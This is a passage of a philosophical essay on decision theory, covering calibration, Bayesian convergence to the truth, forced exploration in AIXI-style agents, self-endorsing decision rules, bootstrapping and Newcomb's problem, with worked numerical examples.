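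The theorem goes beyond the usual check and covers any method of selecting days that uses only the information available when the forecaster makes each forecast, such as selecting every day that follows a wet one. If the method selects infinitely many days, the forecaster gives probability 1 to the claim that the gap between his average forecast on those days and the proportion that are wet will shrink to zero. This is because each forecast is his own expected value for the result, counting rain as 1 and dry weather as 0. By his credences, each difference between result and forecast therefore has an expected value of zero, whatever came before, and the average of these differences tends to zero as the days accumulate.

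Suppose that each day he also names a temperature that he thinks the next day's maximum is equally likely to exceed or not. By his own credences, the results are like tosses of a fair coin, so he gives a probability below one in a billion to the maximum exceeding his figure on 80 of the first 100 days. Yet if this happens, he still gives a probability of 1/2 to the next maximum exceeding his next figure, because that is how he chooses the figure, and he remains certain that he will be calibrated in the long run.

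Dawid regards this as a problem for the theory of coherence rather than a point in its favour. Real forecasters are often badly calibrated, and he thinks a reasonable person shouldn't give probability zero to something that may well happen. He suggests treating one's own credences like a statistical system for medical diagnosis, which people use while it seems to work and replace when its predictions go wrong. He admits that replacing credences this way is incoherent and that the new ones aren't guaranteed to do better.

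The statistician Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with the article, finds nothing unreasonable in the theorem. He writes that coherence is a very mild requirement. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and no others is coherent, though Kadane doesn't expect her forecasts to stay accurate for long. He also asks which finite record should persuade forecasters that they are miscalibrated, given that a full set of credences already includes a response to every possible record. This is a fair point about coherence, but it means that forecasters' confidence in their own calibration carries very little weight, since the odd-day forecaster is just as certain of being calibrated as anyone else.

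Oakes (1985) answered a question Dawid had raised by showing that no coherent forecaster can avoid miscalibration altogether. For any coherent forecasting method, the weather could behave in a way that makes the forecasts miscalibrated. For example, the chance of rain might be 80% whenever the forecast is 30%, and 20% whenever the forecast is 80%.

The agent who always obeys is already calibrated in fact, since she predicts a reward of 0.5 at each step and gets it. AIXI has a similar guarantee. As it follows its own policy, its estimate of what that policy will earn almost surely converges to the true value, even with a dogmatic prior. Calibration does not help the obedient agent because the mistake that loses her reward is about actions she never takes, and her calibrated forecasts cover only what she does.

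### Certain of reaching the truth

A related theorem about hypotheses shows that, under fairly general conditions, a Bayesian agent (one who updates coherent credences on evidence) is certain that her credences will converge to the truth about any question that the whole sequence of observations would settle. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride) that this certainty is a defect.

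In one of his examples, an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to say whether it is periodic, meaning that some block of digits repeats for ever. Any finite run of digits could be the start of a periodic or a non-periodic sequence. Suppose she gives half her credence to the hypothesis that a fair coin generates the digits, and divides the other half among a list of periodic sequences. The sequence of all 0s gets nine-tenths of that second half, the sequence of all 1s gets nine-tenths of what is left, the next sequence on the list gets nine-tenths of the remainder, and so on.

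An opponent who chooses the digits can make her keep changing her mind. Her credence that the sequence is periodic starts at 1/2. The opponent shows a 1, which rules out the sequence of all 0s, and her credence falls to 1/6 or less. He then shows three more 1s. These fit the sequence of all 1s, but the fair coin had only one chance in eight of producing them, so her credence rises to at least 0.59. A 0 then rules out the sequence of all 1s and brings her credence below 0.25. The opponent then follows the most probable periodic sequence that still fits until her credence passes 1/2 again, and then departs from it. If he continues forever, she never settles on an answer.

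Belot proves that every prior fails to reach the right answer on infinitely many sequences of digits, and gives the set of those sequences zero probability. For any open-minded prior, meaning one that no finite amount of data can make settle permanently on an answer, this set is large in one sense. If two players build a sequence by taking turns to add a block of digits of any length, the second can always make sure that an agent with that prior fails on the finished sequence, whatever the first player adds.

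Belot objects that Bayesians aren't allowed to admit they might fail, not that they fail, since any other method of answering the question would also fail on some sequences. An agent can choose a prior and then worry about its failures, but if she changes it to deal with them, the new prior will have failures of its own and will also give them zero probability. Bayesians can, however, admit they might fail when the evidence couldn't settle the question, as when someone has to determine from a sequence of tosses whether a coin is a nickel or a dime.

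Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, replies that the argument works only against Bayesians who accept countable additivity. This principle applies to infinitely many exclusive possibilities that can be listed one after another, and it requires the probability that one of them is true to equal the sum of their probabilities. Suppose a person knows that a whole number has been picked and regards every number as equally likely. She has to give each number a credence of 0, although she is certain that one of them was picked. Countable additivity forbids this, because the zeros add up to 0. Bayesians who reject the principle may doubt, even very strongly, that they will converge to the truth. This makes room for humility, but it also removes the general guarantee of convergence that other Bayesians had found reassuring.

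In *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), Simon Huttegger questions whether the failures matter. He argues that nobody ever sees an infinite sequence, and that such sequences are useful only as idealised versions of very long ones. If the agent's prior is open-minded, any finite run of digits that begins a sequence on which she fails also begins one on which she succeeds, so she could never tell from the evidence which kind she has. She always reaches the truth on questions that a finite number of observations would settle.

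Huttegger also doubts that being open-minded in Belot's sense is always good. Suppose someone tosses a coin of unknown bias and asks whether the results will eventually be all heads or all tails. After seeing one head and one tail, they may reasonably become certain that this won't happen, because the coin can't have two identical sides. And nobody can be open-minded about every question at once, since any prior must give some sets of sequences zero probability.

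Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018), object to the sense in which Belot's sets are large. They argue that the conditions behind his criticism would themselves require extreme credences about how observed frequencies behave in the long run. In the two-player game, for instance, the second player could also make the proportion of 1s swing between nearly 0 and nearly 1 forever, so by the same standard a typical sequence has no stable frequency. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019), reply that Belot does not endorse those conditions and that a more compelling version of his argument is available. Huttegger, in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), accepts that standard probability theory can't adequately represent hypotheses that finite evidence never approaches, and proposes a nonstandard theory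 that can.

Huttegger's earlier reply seems right about ordinary inquiry, where people want answers after finitely many observations. But it doesn't help the agent who always obeys. Deviating once would answer her question, and her failure to learn the answer is already complete after the first step.

### Forced exploration

The usual repair is to make an agent sometimes try actions that look worse to her. The shopkeeper could go back to the high price for customers number 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, which makes 100 of the first 10,000 customers. If the high price really is worse, each trial loses 0.25, so the trials cost about 25 in all, compared with the 4,500 she would earn by charging everyone the low price. The proportion of trials shrinks towards zero, but their number grows without limit, so in the long run she is practically certain to find out which price is better.

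These trials are still a mistake by her own discounted calculation. Her original policy maximised expected profit, so no policy that adds trials to it can rank higher. Someone who wants her to explore has to appeal to something other than her own ranking, such as her average profit over a very long run.

Similar methods exist for agents like AIXI. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to a Bayesian agent. Leike and Hutter report that, in every computable environment and whichever machine supplies the prior, the average gap between the reward BayesExp gets and the best it could get from its current position almost surely shrinks to zero. With Thompson sampling, another method, the agent draws an environment at random according to its credences, acts for a while as if that environment were the real one, and then draws again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025)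 also names Thompson sampling as a way to reduce the problems bad priors cause.

Each of the obedient agent's draws has a 0.01 probability of selecting the hypothesis that deviating earns 1 for ever. She has a 63% chance of deviating within 100 draws and, because her credences don't change until she deviates, she is practically certain to do so eventually. If deviating does earn 1 for ever, her income doubles. If it earns 0 for ever, she loses all her future income, and knowing the truth doesn't help her.

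This disaster would satisfy the guarantee for BayesExp. After the agent has deviated, the best she can earn from her new position is 0, which is what she earns, so the gap is zero. Leike and Hutter raise this as an objection to the standard, and they also object that BayesExp must take actions that, by its own credences, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A stricter standard requires the gap itself to vanish, not just its average, but no agent can meet it in every computable environment.

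The problem is easier when mistakes can be undone. Leike and Hutter note that, in one class of environments where an agent can always return to any situation she has left, an ordinary Bayesian agent will eventually act optimally without forced exploration, provided that she takes an ever longer view of the future. But she can rely on this result only if she knows that her environment is of this kind. Whoever decides whether to make the obedient agent explore must judge how likely it is that deviating is a trap, and a million obedient steps provide no evidence about that.

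## How much evidence self-endorsement gives

The obedient agent's million steps give her no evidence about deviating, because her record would be the same whether deviating led to good or bad results. We can assess a rule's endorsement of itself in the same way, by comparing how likely the endorsement would be if the rule were correct with how likely it would be if the rule were incorrect.

Suppose she has a credence of 0.05 that a particular decision rule is correct, and then finds that it recommends itself. Assume for now that a correct rule always would, and let f be the proportion of incorrect rules that would too. By Bayes' rule, her new credence is the probability that the rule is correct and passes, divided by the total probability that it passes:

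0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95f).

| Incorrect rules that pass | Credence after the rule passes |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.055 |
| 50% | 0.095 |
| 10% | 0.34 |
| 1% | 0.84 |

She would have a credence of 0.05 in each rule if she knew that exactly one of 20 was correct and had no idea which. If 90% of the incorrect rules pass the self-endorsement test, about 17 of them remain alongside the correct one, and she has hardly narrowed the search. If 10% pass, only about two incorrect rules remain.

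Passing the self-endorsement test gives no evidence for one passing rule over another. Suppose someone thinks expected-utility maximisation is a thousand times as likely to be correct as expected-utility minimisation. She should still think so after learning that both rules recommend themselves, but her opinion can't have come from the test.

### The pool of candidates

The value of f depends on which rules she counts as candidates. Suppose her candidates are maximin, maximax and the versions of Hurwicz's criterion, and she can't exclude any decision problem. Then all of them pass, and she learns nothing from the test. If she adds many versions of risk-weighted expected utility, most of which fail, then passing is stronger evidence for maximin, even though maximin itself hasn't changed.

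Admitting invented rules usually raises f. Adding Primo's first instruction to a rule that fails produces one that passes. If the pool contains such a version of every rule, at least half of its members pass. Requiring rules to be structural excludes these versions, but one can still produce rivals by reversing the sign of every utility before applying a rule. Doing this to the maximiser gives the minimiser. If the original rule recommends itself whatever the agent's utilities are, so does the reversed version. Unless the two make the same choices, at most one is correct, so someone who starts with equal credence in both cannot raise either above 0.5 by learning that both pass.

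How a rule came to be proposed also matters. Suppose each incorrect rule has a 10% chance of passing, but a theorist whose rule fails revises it and tries again, for up to 20 attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, 88% of theorists who start with an incorrect rule end up with one that passes. A reader who sees only the final version should raise her credence from 0.05 to about 0.057. If she took it for a first attempt, she would raise it to 0.34.

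### How the Allais preferences lead to failure

Self-endorsement can be evidence that a rule is correct only if some incorrect rules fail to endorse themselves, and some rules with serious defenders do fail. Pettigrew and colleagues show that structural rules permitting the Allais preferences fail, using the investor who is 11% confident that her stockbroker will have to choose between the safe investment and the risky one. The table combines this 11% with her credence of 1/11 that the company will go bust. The fallback is what she receives if the broker doesn't have to choose.

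| Instruction | Choice arises, company goes bust (1%) | Choice arises, company survives (10%) | No choice arises (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | £1 million | £1 million | fallback |
| Risky | nothing | £5 million | fallback |

If the fallback is £1 million, the two instructions match the options in Allais's first choice, so an investor with the Allais preferences tells the broker to play safe. If the fallback is nothing, the instructions match the options in his second choice, so she tells the broker to take the risk.

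Now suppose she faces the two investments herself. The fallback no longer matters, because the choice has arisen. If her rule requires the risky investment, it forbids her to give the matching instruction when the fallback is £1 million. If it requires the safe one, it forbids her to give the matching instruction when the fallback is nothing. Either way, her rule undermines itself in some situation.

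Her rule might instead treat the two investments as equally good. If the tie is exact, adding £1 to both possible payoffs of the risky investment makes her strictly prefer it. But £1 is presumably too little to change her preference for the safe instruction when the fallback is £1 million, so her rule undermines itself again.

Risk-weighted expected utility with squared probabilities is an example. Let nothing, £1 million and £5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. If the investor chooses for herself, the safe investment is worth 1 and the risky one is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she takes the risk. If she is writing instructions and the fallback is £1 million, the safe instruction is worth 1 and the risky one is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, so she tells her broker to choose the safe investment, even though she would choose the risky one herself.

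Such rules violate a principle that the economist Jacob Marschak stated in 1950. It requires anyone who prefers one option to another to keep that preference when each is mixed in the same proportion with the same third option, which here is the fallback. Pettigrew and colleagues point out that any violation of this principle yields a similar case.

A defender may object that the 11% and the fallback were chosen to make the rule fail. Any rule endorses its own picks when the agent is certain which problem she will face, and most people will never be in the investor's position. Pettigrew and colleagues admit they have no general theorem about how often risk-sensitive rules fail. But they tested risk-weighted expected utility on choices between two options in two states, with nine credences, 15 powers in place of the square, and 25 distributions over the utilities the agent might face. In all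 3,375 combinations, the agent strictly prefers a strategy that her own rule would never lead her to follow.

Verity's tennis tickets provide an everyday example. *Lecture 4* (Pettigrew 2025), the handout that introduces her, also presents her as a user of Buchak's rule. Suppose she squares probabilities and has a credence of 1/3 that Paolini will win. She buys a ticket that pays £10 if Paolini wins whenever it costs less than (1/3)² × £10, or about £1.11. Now suppose she evaluates this policy before she knows the price, and thinks every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely. The probability that she will buy a ticket and win is only about 3.7%, which squaring reduces to 0.14%. By her rule, the policy is worth about −7p, compared with 0 for never buying. Someone who cubes probabilities would buy only below 37p. Verity values that policy at about −1p, so she would rather leave the decision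 to that person than make it herself.

### Whether a correct rule could fail

The calculation with Bayes' rule assumed that a correct rule always passes. Pettigrew's argument that a self-undermining rule can't be correct supports this assumption, but it relies on the premise that choosing by the correct rule is never impermissible. Using a correct rule might be impermissible if it took too long or if the person was likely to misapply it. Pettigrew and colleagues reply that neither problem explains the investor's case, since her rule forbids its own use even when using it takes no time or effort and she never makes a mistake.

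They also argue that a self-undermining rule creates a dilemma. When the investor faces the two investments, her rule requires the risky one, yet the same rule would have required her to commit beforehand to the safe one. People sometimes have good reason to bind themselves. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected the Sirens' song to change what he wanted. Causal decision theorists may pay to become one-boxers before the predictor fills the boxes, because this affects what the predictor puts in them. But the investor doesn't expect her values or judgement to change, and her instructions have no effect on the company or on whether the choice arises.

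One could reply, as in the comparison with Primo, that the rule applies only to ordinary decisions, but that means no longer treating it as structural. Anyone who says this would also have to explain why a person may prefer a lottery when she buys a ticket for it but not when she gets the same chances by writing to her broker.

Another reply is that the investor should learn differently. When she finds out that the choice has arisen, the standard method of updating leaves her credence that the company will go bust at 1/11, since the two are unrelated. She could instead adopt whatever credence would make her rule pick the safe investment, in line with her instructions. Pettigrew and colleagues accept that this would remove the conflict, and that several standard arguments for the usual method assume expected-utility maximisation, which her rule departs from. They still call the reply "a significant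 bullet to bite".

Under the squared rule, the risky investment is worth 2q², where q is her credence that the company will survive, so she prefers the safe one only if q is below 0.71. She would have to raise her credence in bankruptcy from 9% to more than 29% merely on hearing that the broker must choose. If the fallback had been nothing, she would have no reason to change her credence, so her opinion of the company would depend on what she would have received if the choice had never arisen.

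A third reply is that the investor should choose a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak holds that users of her rule can be rational over time in this way. Buchak also defends sophisticated choice, in which a person predicts her later preferences and plans around them, though Rachael Briggs disputes that this helps. A resolute investor with a fallback of £1 million takes the safe investment even when she faces the choice herself. Her plans and choices then agree, but only because she now applies her rule to whole plans rather than to the decision in front of her. That is a different rule, and defending it means giving up the claim that risk-weighted expected utility is correct for each decision as it comes. Her choice of investment must also depend on a fallback she can no longer receive.

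These replies don't seem strong enough to save the original rule, but a reader might give them some credence. Suppose she thinks a correct rule has a 20% chance of failing and an incorrect rule has a 10% chance of passing. Failing would reduce her credence that a rule is correct from 0.05 to about 0.012 instead of to zero, and passing would raise it to about 0.30. If an incorrect rule has a 90% chance of passing, however, passing would reduce her credence to about 0.045, because incorrect rules would then pass more often than correct ones.

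### Rules for uncertain credences

People who agree about how a rule works may still disagree about whether it passes the test of self-endorsement. In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew claimed that nearly all decision rules for people with a range of credences are self-undermining. He and his colleagues made more limited claims in the version they published in *Theory and Decision* in October 2025.

One of their examples comes from the economist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone will draw one ball, and the agent will face one of two choices between bets. She values each pound equally.

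| | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1: bet on red | £10 | £0 | £0 |
| Choice 1: bet on black | £1 | £11 | £1 |
| Choice 2: bet against black | £11 | £1 | £11 |
| Choice 2: bet against red | £0 | £10 | £10 |

The rule Γ-Maximin compares options by their lowest expected utility over the agent's range of credences. In the first choice, a bet on red is worth £3.33 whatever the proportions, but a bet on black is worth £1 if there are no black balls. In the second choice, a bet against red is always worth £6.67, but a bet against black could be worth as little as £4.33. Γ-Maximin therefore requires the bet on red in the first choice and the bet against red in the second.

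If the two choices are equally likely to arise, Γ-Maximin's picks yield £5 on average and the opposite picks yield £6, whatever colour comes up. Γ-Maximin therefore forbids the only strategy that matches its own picks, which makes it self-undermining in the same way as the rules that permit the Allais preferences.

E-Admissibility is more lenient, permitting any option that has the highest expected utility according to at least one credence in the agent's range. It therefore permits all four bets. But when she uses it to choose a strategy, it forbids betting on red in the first choice and against red in the second. The first bet is best only if her credence in black is at most 7/30, and the second only if it is at least 13/30, so no single credence makes both best. It permits betting on black in the first choice and against black in the second, because that strategy is best for every credence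 between 7/30 and 13/30.

Tossing a coin between the permitted bets is also forbidden, because a person who did so would average £5.50 whatever colour came up, when she could have averaged £6. To satisfy E-Admissibility at both levels, she has to choose as if she had settled on one credence, even though she adopted the rule because she couldn't settle on one. Pettigrew and colleagues leave open how far this differs from maximising expected utility with any credence the evidence allows.

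A related rule, Maximality, forbids an option only if some single alternative is better according to every credence in the range. If the two choices are equally likely, Maximality also forbids the picks that Γ-Maximin requires. If the agent thinks the first choice has only a 10% chance of arising, Maximality forbids no strategy.

In the handout, Pettigrew calls a rule strongly self-undermining if it forbids every strategy that matches it, and weakly self-undermining if it forbids some of them. According to published results, E-Admissibility and Maximality can be weakly self-undermining, but they aren't strongly so under the assumptions that Pettigrew and colleagues make. Whether they pass therefore depends on whether a rule must permit all of its matching strategies or only one. Requiring all of them can exclude these two carefully argued rules while still admitting the absurd permissive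 rule, which permits everything.

### A gauge that checks itself

The philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a test that a fuel gauge can't fail. Roxanne doesn't know whether her car's gauge is reliable. Every day for several weeks, she sees that it reads "full", concludes that the tank is full, and notes that the reading matches the contents of the tank. She then infers from the unbroken run of matches that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping.

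Titelbaum (2010), in *Tell me you love me*, explains what is wrong with it. Roxanne could have predicted the run of matches before she started, since she was going to take each reading as the truth about the tank. He calls an investigation of a claim "no-lose" if it meets three conditions:

- The person doesn't yet have justification for the claim.
- She knows that the investigation won't give her justification for denying it.
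- She knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will give her justification for believing it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct account of justification rules out such investigations, except in special cases such as those that involve memory loss. In his main example, the King of England wants to know whether a jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he is one and to invent convincing stories if he isn't. The jester is a ladies' man, so every story he tells is true. If the King could justify believing that the jester is a ladies' man by believing each story and combining them, he could justify almost any belief by arranging in advance to receive evidence for it.

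The second condition concerns what the investigator knows. If there is oil under her feet, drilling is bound to find it, but drilling is still a fair test because she doesn't know that in advance. Titelbaum defines the conditions this way so that he doesn't have to decide what would have happened in other possible situations.

A person who updates by Bayes' rule cannot have a no-lose test of this kind. In the example with f at 10%, the probability that the rule passes is 0.05 + 0.095 = 0.145. Her credence will become about 0.345 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The probability-weighted average of these is 0.05, her current credence. This average always equals her current credence, so a result can raise her credence only if another possible result would lower it. Titelbaum's claim needs a separate argument because it is about justification, which need not follow the arithmetic of credences.

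Roxanne could get evidence that her gauge is reliable by checking it against a dipstick. Suppose the gauge has five marks, a reliable gauge always agrees with the dipstick, and a broken one agrees a fifth of the time by chance. If she starts with a credence of 0.5 that the gauge is reliable, one agreement raises her credence to 0.83 and three raise it to 0.99. Comparing the gauge with itself leaves her credence at 0.5, however many times she does it.

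A source that she can't check against another is a harder case. If she may rely on her eyesight before she knows that it is reliable, she can apparently use it as she used the gauge and take its own record as proof of its reliability. Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, argues that denying her this basic knowledge demands too much reflection from ordinary people. Van Cleve goes further and argues that any theory that rules out bootstrapping leads to scepticism. They may be right that people can know things through unchecked sources, but it doesn't follow that comparing a source with itself gives anyone further reason to trust it.

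### Self-support that could have been absent

The philosopher William Alston distinguished trivial from significant self-support. Anyone can support sense perception trivially by looking at a cup, concluding that there is a cup, and counting this as a success for her eyes. A crystal gazer can support his method just as easily. But people who rely on perception have also learned to predict what they will perceive later, to bring about many of the results they want, and to explain how light reaches the eye and how the eye responds. Alston considered this support significant even though it is still circular, since people check their predictions by perceiving. It is significant because the predictions might have failed constantly, or anatomists might have found that the eye doesn't respond to light.

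These cases suggest that passing the test is evidence for a rule only if, as far as the person applying the test knew, the rule could have given a verdict against itself. The permissive rule fails this condition, because anyone who understands it can see that it never forbids anything.

Expected-utility maximisation is mathematically certain to recommend itself, but a person who hasn't seen the proof may not know this, just as she may not know the answer to a long multiplication. Working through the proof can therefore give her some evidence that the rule is correct. This evidence is weaker the more incorrect rules she expects to have a similar proof, and she will expect more of them once she notices that the same three-line proof works for expected-utility minimisation.

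The possibility of an unfavourable verdict is also not enough to make self-endorsement evidence for a rule. Counterinduction could have returned a verdict against itself, but it endorses itself when its forecasts have been failing and rejects itself when they have been succeeding. Self-endorsement counts in a rule's favour only if an unfavourable verdict is more likely when the rule is bad than when it is good.

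Training can also lead people to endorse a method whether or not it is good. Suppose a medical school teaches its own method of diagnosis and passes only students who become convinced of it. If the method is good, 95% of graduates will endorse it, and if it is bad, 90% will. A graduate's endorsement then multiplies the odds that the method is good by only 95/90, or about 1.06. A graduate's rejection is much stronger evidence. It is twice as likely if the method is bad, so it halves the odds that the method is good.

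### Theories that prove their own consistency

In mathematics, self-endorsement can be conclusive evidence against a theory. A formal theory consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if nobody can derive both a statement and its negation. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, published in 1931, applies to theories whose axioms a computer program could list and which contain enough arithmetic to describe their own proofs. If such a theory proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent.

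An inconsistent theory proves its own consistency, because in classical logic it proves every statement. Suppose someone has derived both P and not-P from the theory. From P she can infer "P or Q" for any statement Q, and from that and not-P she can infer Q. Q can be the statement that the theory is consistent.

Suppose a mathematician is 95% sure that her new theory is consistent, and then finds that it proves its own consistency. If Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to the theory, her credence should fall to zero, because every inconsistent theory of this kind proves its own consistency and no consistent one does. The theorem doesn't apply to decision rules, which recommend themselves by ranking options rather than by proving consistency. But the example shows that passing a self-endorsement test can count against a candidate, as it did for the reader who suspected that correct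 rules fail the test more often than incorrect ones.

A consistent theory can even prove that it is inconsistent. Suppose ordinary arithmetic is consistent, and we add the axiom that it is inconsistent. Ordinary arithmetic can't refute the new axiom, since that would mean proving its own consistency, so the enlarged theory is consistent. Yet the enlarged theory proves its own inconsistency, because it contains ordinary arithmetic and an axiom that ordinary arithmetic is inconsistent. This is no counterexample to Pettigrew's argument, because the new axiom is false and so the enlarged theory isn't correct.

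Gödel's theorem allows weaker kinds of self-endorsement. For any particular number n, ordinary arithmetic proves that none of its own proofs with fewer than n symbols ends in a contradiction. An inconsistent theory proves the same about itself, so such a proof doesn't distinguish a consistent theory from an inconsistent one. The logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency outright, but they avoid Gödel's theorem only because they are too weak to prove that every two numbers have a product.

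Any proof that arithmetic is consistent has to use assumptions from outside arithmetic. Gerhard Gentzen gave such a proof in 1936, using a form of induction that ordinary arithmetic can't justify. His proof can persuade only someone who already accepts that form of induction.

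## Judging decision theories by what they earn

Like Gentzen, anyone judging a decision rule by more than whether it endorses itself needs an outside assumption. The least controversial candidate is dominance, because hardly anyone defends choosing an option when another is never worse and sometimes better.

Manski (2008) argues in *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* that dominance is close to being the only standard that everyone should accept. He describes a farmer who can plant corn, plant soy or leave a field fallow. Soy costs 1 to plant, the harvest will be between 0.5 and 1, and the price will be between 2 and 3, but the farmer can't put probabilities on the price. Even the smallest harvest at the lowest price covers the cost, so planting soy dominates leaving the field fallow.

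Neither crop dominates the other. Corn could lose 1 or earn 3, while soy earns between 0 and 2, so a farmer using maximin would plant soy and one using maximax would plant corn. A farmer maximising expected profit could plant either. If he expects the highest price for corn and the lowest for soy, corn earns 1 on average and soy 0.5. If he expects the lowest price for both, corn earns 0 on average and soy still earns 0.5. Manski considers both crops rational choices. He would offer the farmer a menu of decision rules and explain how each works, but he declines to say which to use, because what the farmer wants and knows does not determine the answer.

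When probabilities are available, Manski adds a stronger requirement, that a rule never choose a stochastically dominated option. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility and a better chance of reaching some, even if the two do well in different states. The amended expected-utility minimiser, which discards only options that are dominated in the ordinary sense, violated this requirement when it took 1 on tails instead of 100 on heads. Both bets win half the time, but the bet on heads pays more, so it stochastically dominates the bet on tails. The requirement also forbids the ticket on rain in the desert, which Maximin+ permits.

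Someone could amend the minimiser again to discard stochastically dominated options before minimising expected utility. But the new rule can undermine itself. Suppose an agent will face one of two equally likely problems, each with two equally likely states.

| | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1, option a | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Problem 1, option b | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Problem 2, option c | 0 | 2 | 1 |
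| Problem 2, option d | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither option in either problem stochastically dominates the other, so the rule picks a and c. Before the agent knows which problem she will face, those picks give her 0, 1, 1 or 2, each with probability 1/4. Picking b and d would give her 0, 1.5, 1.5 or 10 with the same probabilities. That stochastically dominates picking a and c, so her rule forbids her own strategy. The original minimiser passes the self-endorsement test, but the version amended to satisfy Manski fails it.

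Other rivals to expected-utility maximisation pass both tests. One permits only options with the highest expected square root of utility. It never permits a stochastically dominated option, since a larger utility always has a larger square root. It is also strictly self-recommending, because the three-line proof still works with a square root in place of each utility. Yet it ranks a certain utility of 4 above an even chance of 0 or 10, which has a higher expected utility. Neither option dominates the other, so we can't use dominance to decide which rule is right.

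### Sure losses

A money pump is a series of offers that is certain to leave someone worse off, although she finds each offer attractive when it is made. Verbeek, in *Justifying Rational Choice*, describes an agent who is vulnerable to one. She uses minimax regret, one of the rules Manski lists. This rule measures how far each option falls short of the best one available in each state, and it permits the option whose largest shortfall is smallest.

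| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | $5 | $2 | $10 |
| Lottery B | $10 | $5 | $1 |
| Lottery C | $0 | $10 | $4 |

If she can have any of the three, she picks A, whose largest shortfall is $8, compared with $9 for B and $10 for C. But when she compares them in pairs, her preferences go in a circle. She prefers A to B and B to C, but C to A, because without B the largest shortfalls are $6 for C and $8 for A. If she starts with C, she will pay 10 cents each time to swap C for B, B for A, and A for C. She then has the lottery she began with and 30 cents less.

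If she knows which offers are coming, she can plan to stop at A. But when the last offer arrives, only A and C are left, and she chooses C under her rule. Verbeek doubts that success can settle whether she should keep to her plan, because success would mean getting the best outcome, and someone with circular preferences has no best outcome.

The money pump argument assumes very little, because most rules forbid dominated options and so their users can't easily dismiss a sure loss. Pettigrew makes this point about maximin and the two weather gambles, but he objects that one bad sequence of choices shows little about how well a rule does across all other sequences.

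Manski gives an example in which choices that go in a circle can also guarantee a profit. A farmer has three identical fields. In a good year for corn, a field of corn earns 2 and a field of soy loses 1. In a good year for soy, the figures are reversed. A fallow field earns 0. The farmer must choose between corn and soy for the first field, soy and fallow for the second, and corn and fallow for the third. Suppose he plants corn in the first, plants soy in the second and leaves the third fallow. He has then chosen corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn, and he earns exactly 1 in either kind of year. The only other set of choices that guarantees a profit is the same circle in reverse.

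Pettigrew also mentions philosophers who don't think a sure loss over time is a sign of irrationality. On their view, a different self makes each decision, and none of these selves has chosen badly. If such losses do matter, how much depends on how often a person will meet money pumps and how well she does by following her rule the rest of the time, which suggests comparing the average earnings of different rules.

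### Two ways to count earnings

To average a rule's earnings, one needs a list of problems and a weight for each. Many lists would show no difference between the two leading versions of expected-utility maximisation. Evidential decision theory weights outcomes by how likely they are given that the agent takes an option. Causal decision theory weights them by how likely the option is to bring them about. If w ranges over states that the agent can't influence, the two values of an option a are

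- evidential: Σ_w p(w|a) u(a, w);
- causal: Σ_w p(w) u(a, w).

These are equal whenever the choice gives no evidence about the state. Ordinary decisions are usually like this, at least approximately. For example, carrying an umbrella is good evidence of staying dry only to the extent that it keeps people dry. Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions can't settle which theory is correct.

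The theories recommend different choices in Newcomb's problem, the choice between taking an opaque box alone and taking it together with a sure $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) uses a predictor who has been right 99% of the time.

| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

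People who take one box average 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. People who take both average 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box, and she would do the same with any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. If a causal decision theorist has credence q that the opaque box is full, she values taking it alone at $1,000,000q and taking both at $1,000 more, whatever q is, so she takes both.

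Whether one-boxers or two-boxers earn more in an experiment can depend on when they are trained. Suppose an organiser randomly splits a large group in half and trains one half to take one box and the other half to take both. If she trains them before the predictor studies them, the one-boxers average $990,000 and the two-boxers $11,000. If she trains them after the predictor has filled the boxes, both halves find full boxes equally often. If half the boxes are full, the one-boxers then average $500,000 and the two-boxers $501,000.

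An evidential decision theorist will object that the later training broke the link between choices and predictions that makes the problem interesting. A causal decision theorist will say that only the later training isolated the value of the choice, because the earlier training measured the value of being predictable in a certain way, which a person can no longer change once she is standing in front of the boxes. The researcher Caspar Oesterheld has made the general point that the two theories share no measure of performance. Each theory includes its own view about which comparison measures the value of a choice.

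Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, distinguishes doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. Nearly all one-boxers choose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and nearly all two-boxers choose between nothing and $1,000. The one-boxers are richer, although each of them turned down $1,000. Wells thinks causal decision theorists therefore have a good answer when asked why they aren't rich. He then constructs a different problem in which, he argues, comparing wealth does count against evidential decision theory.

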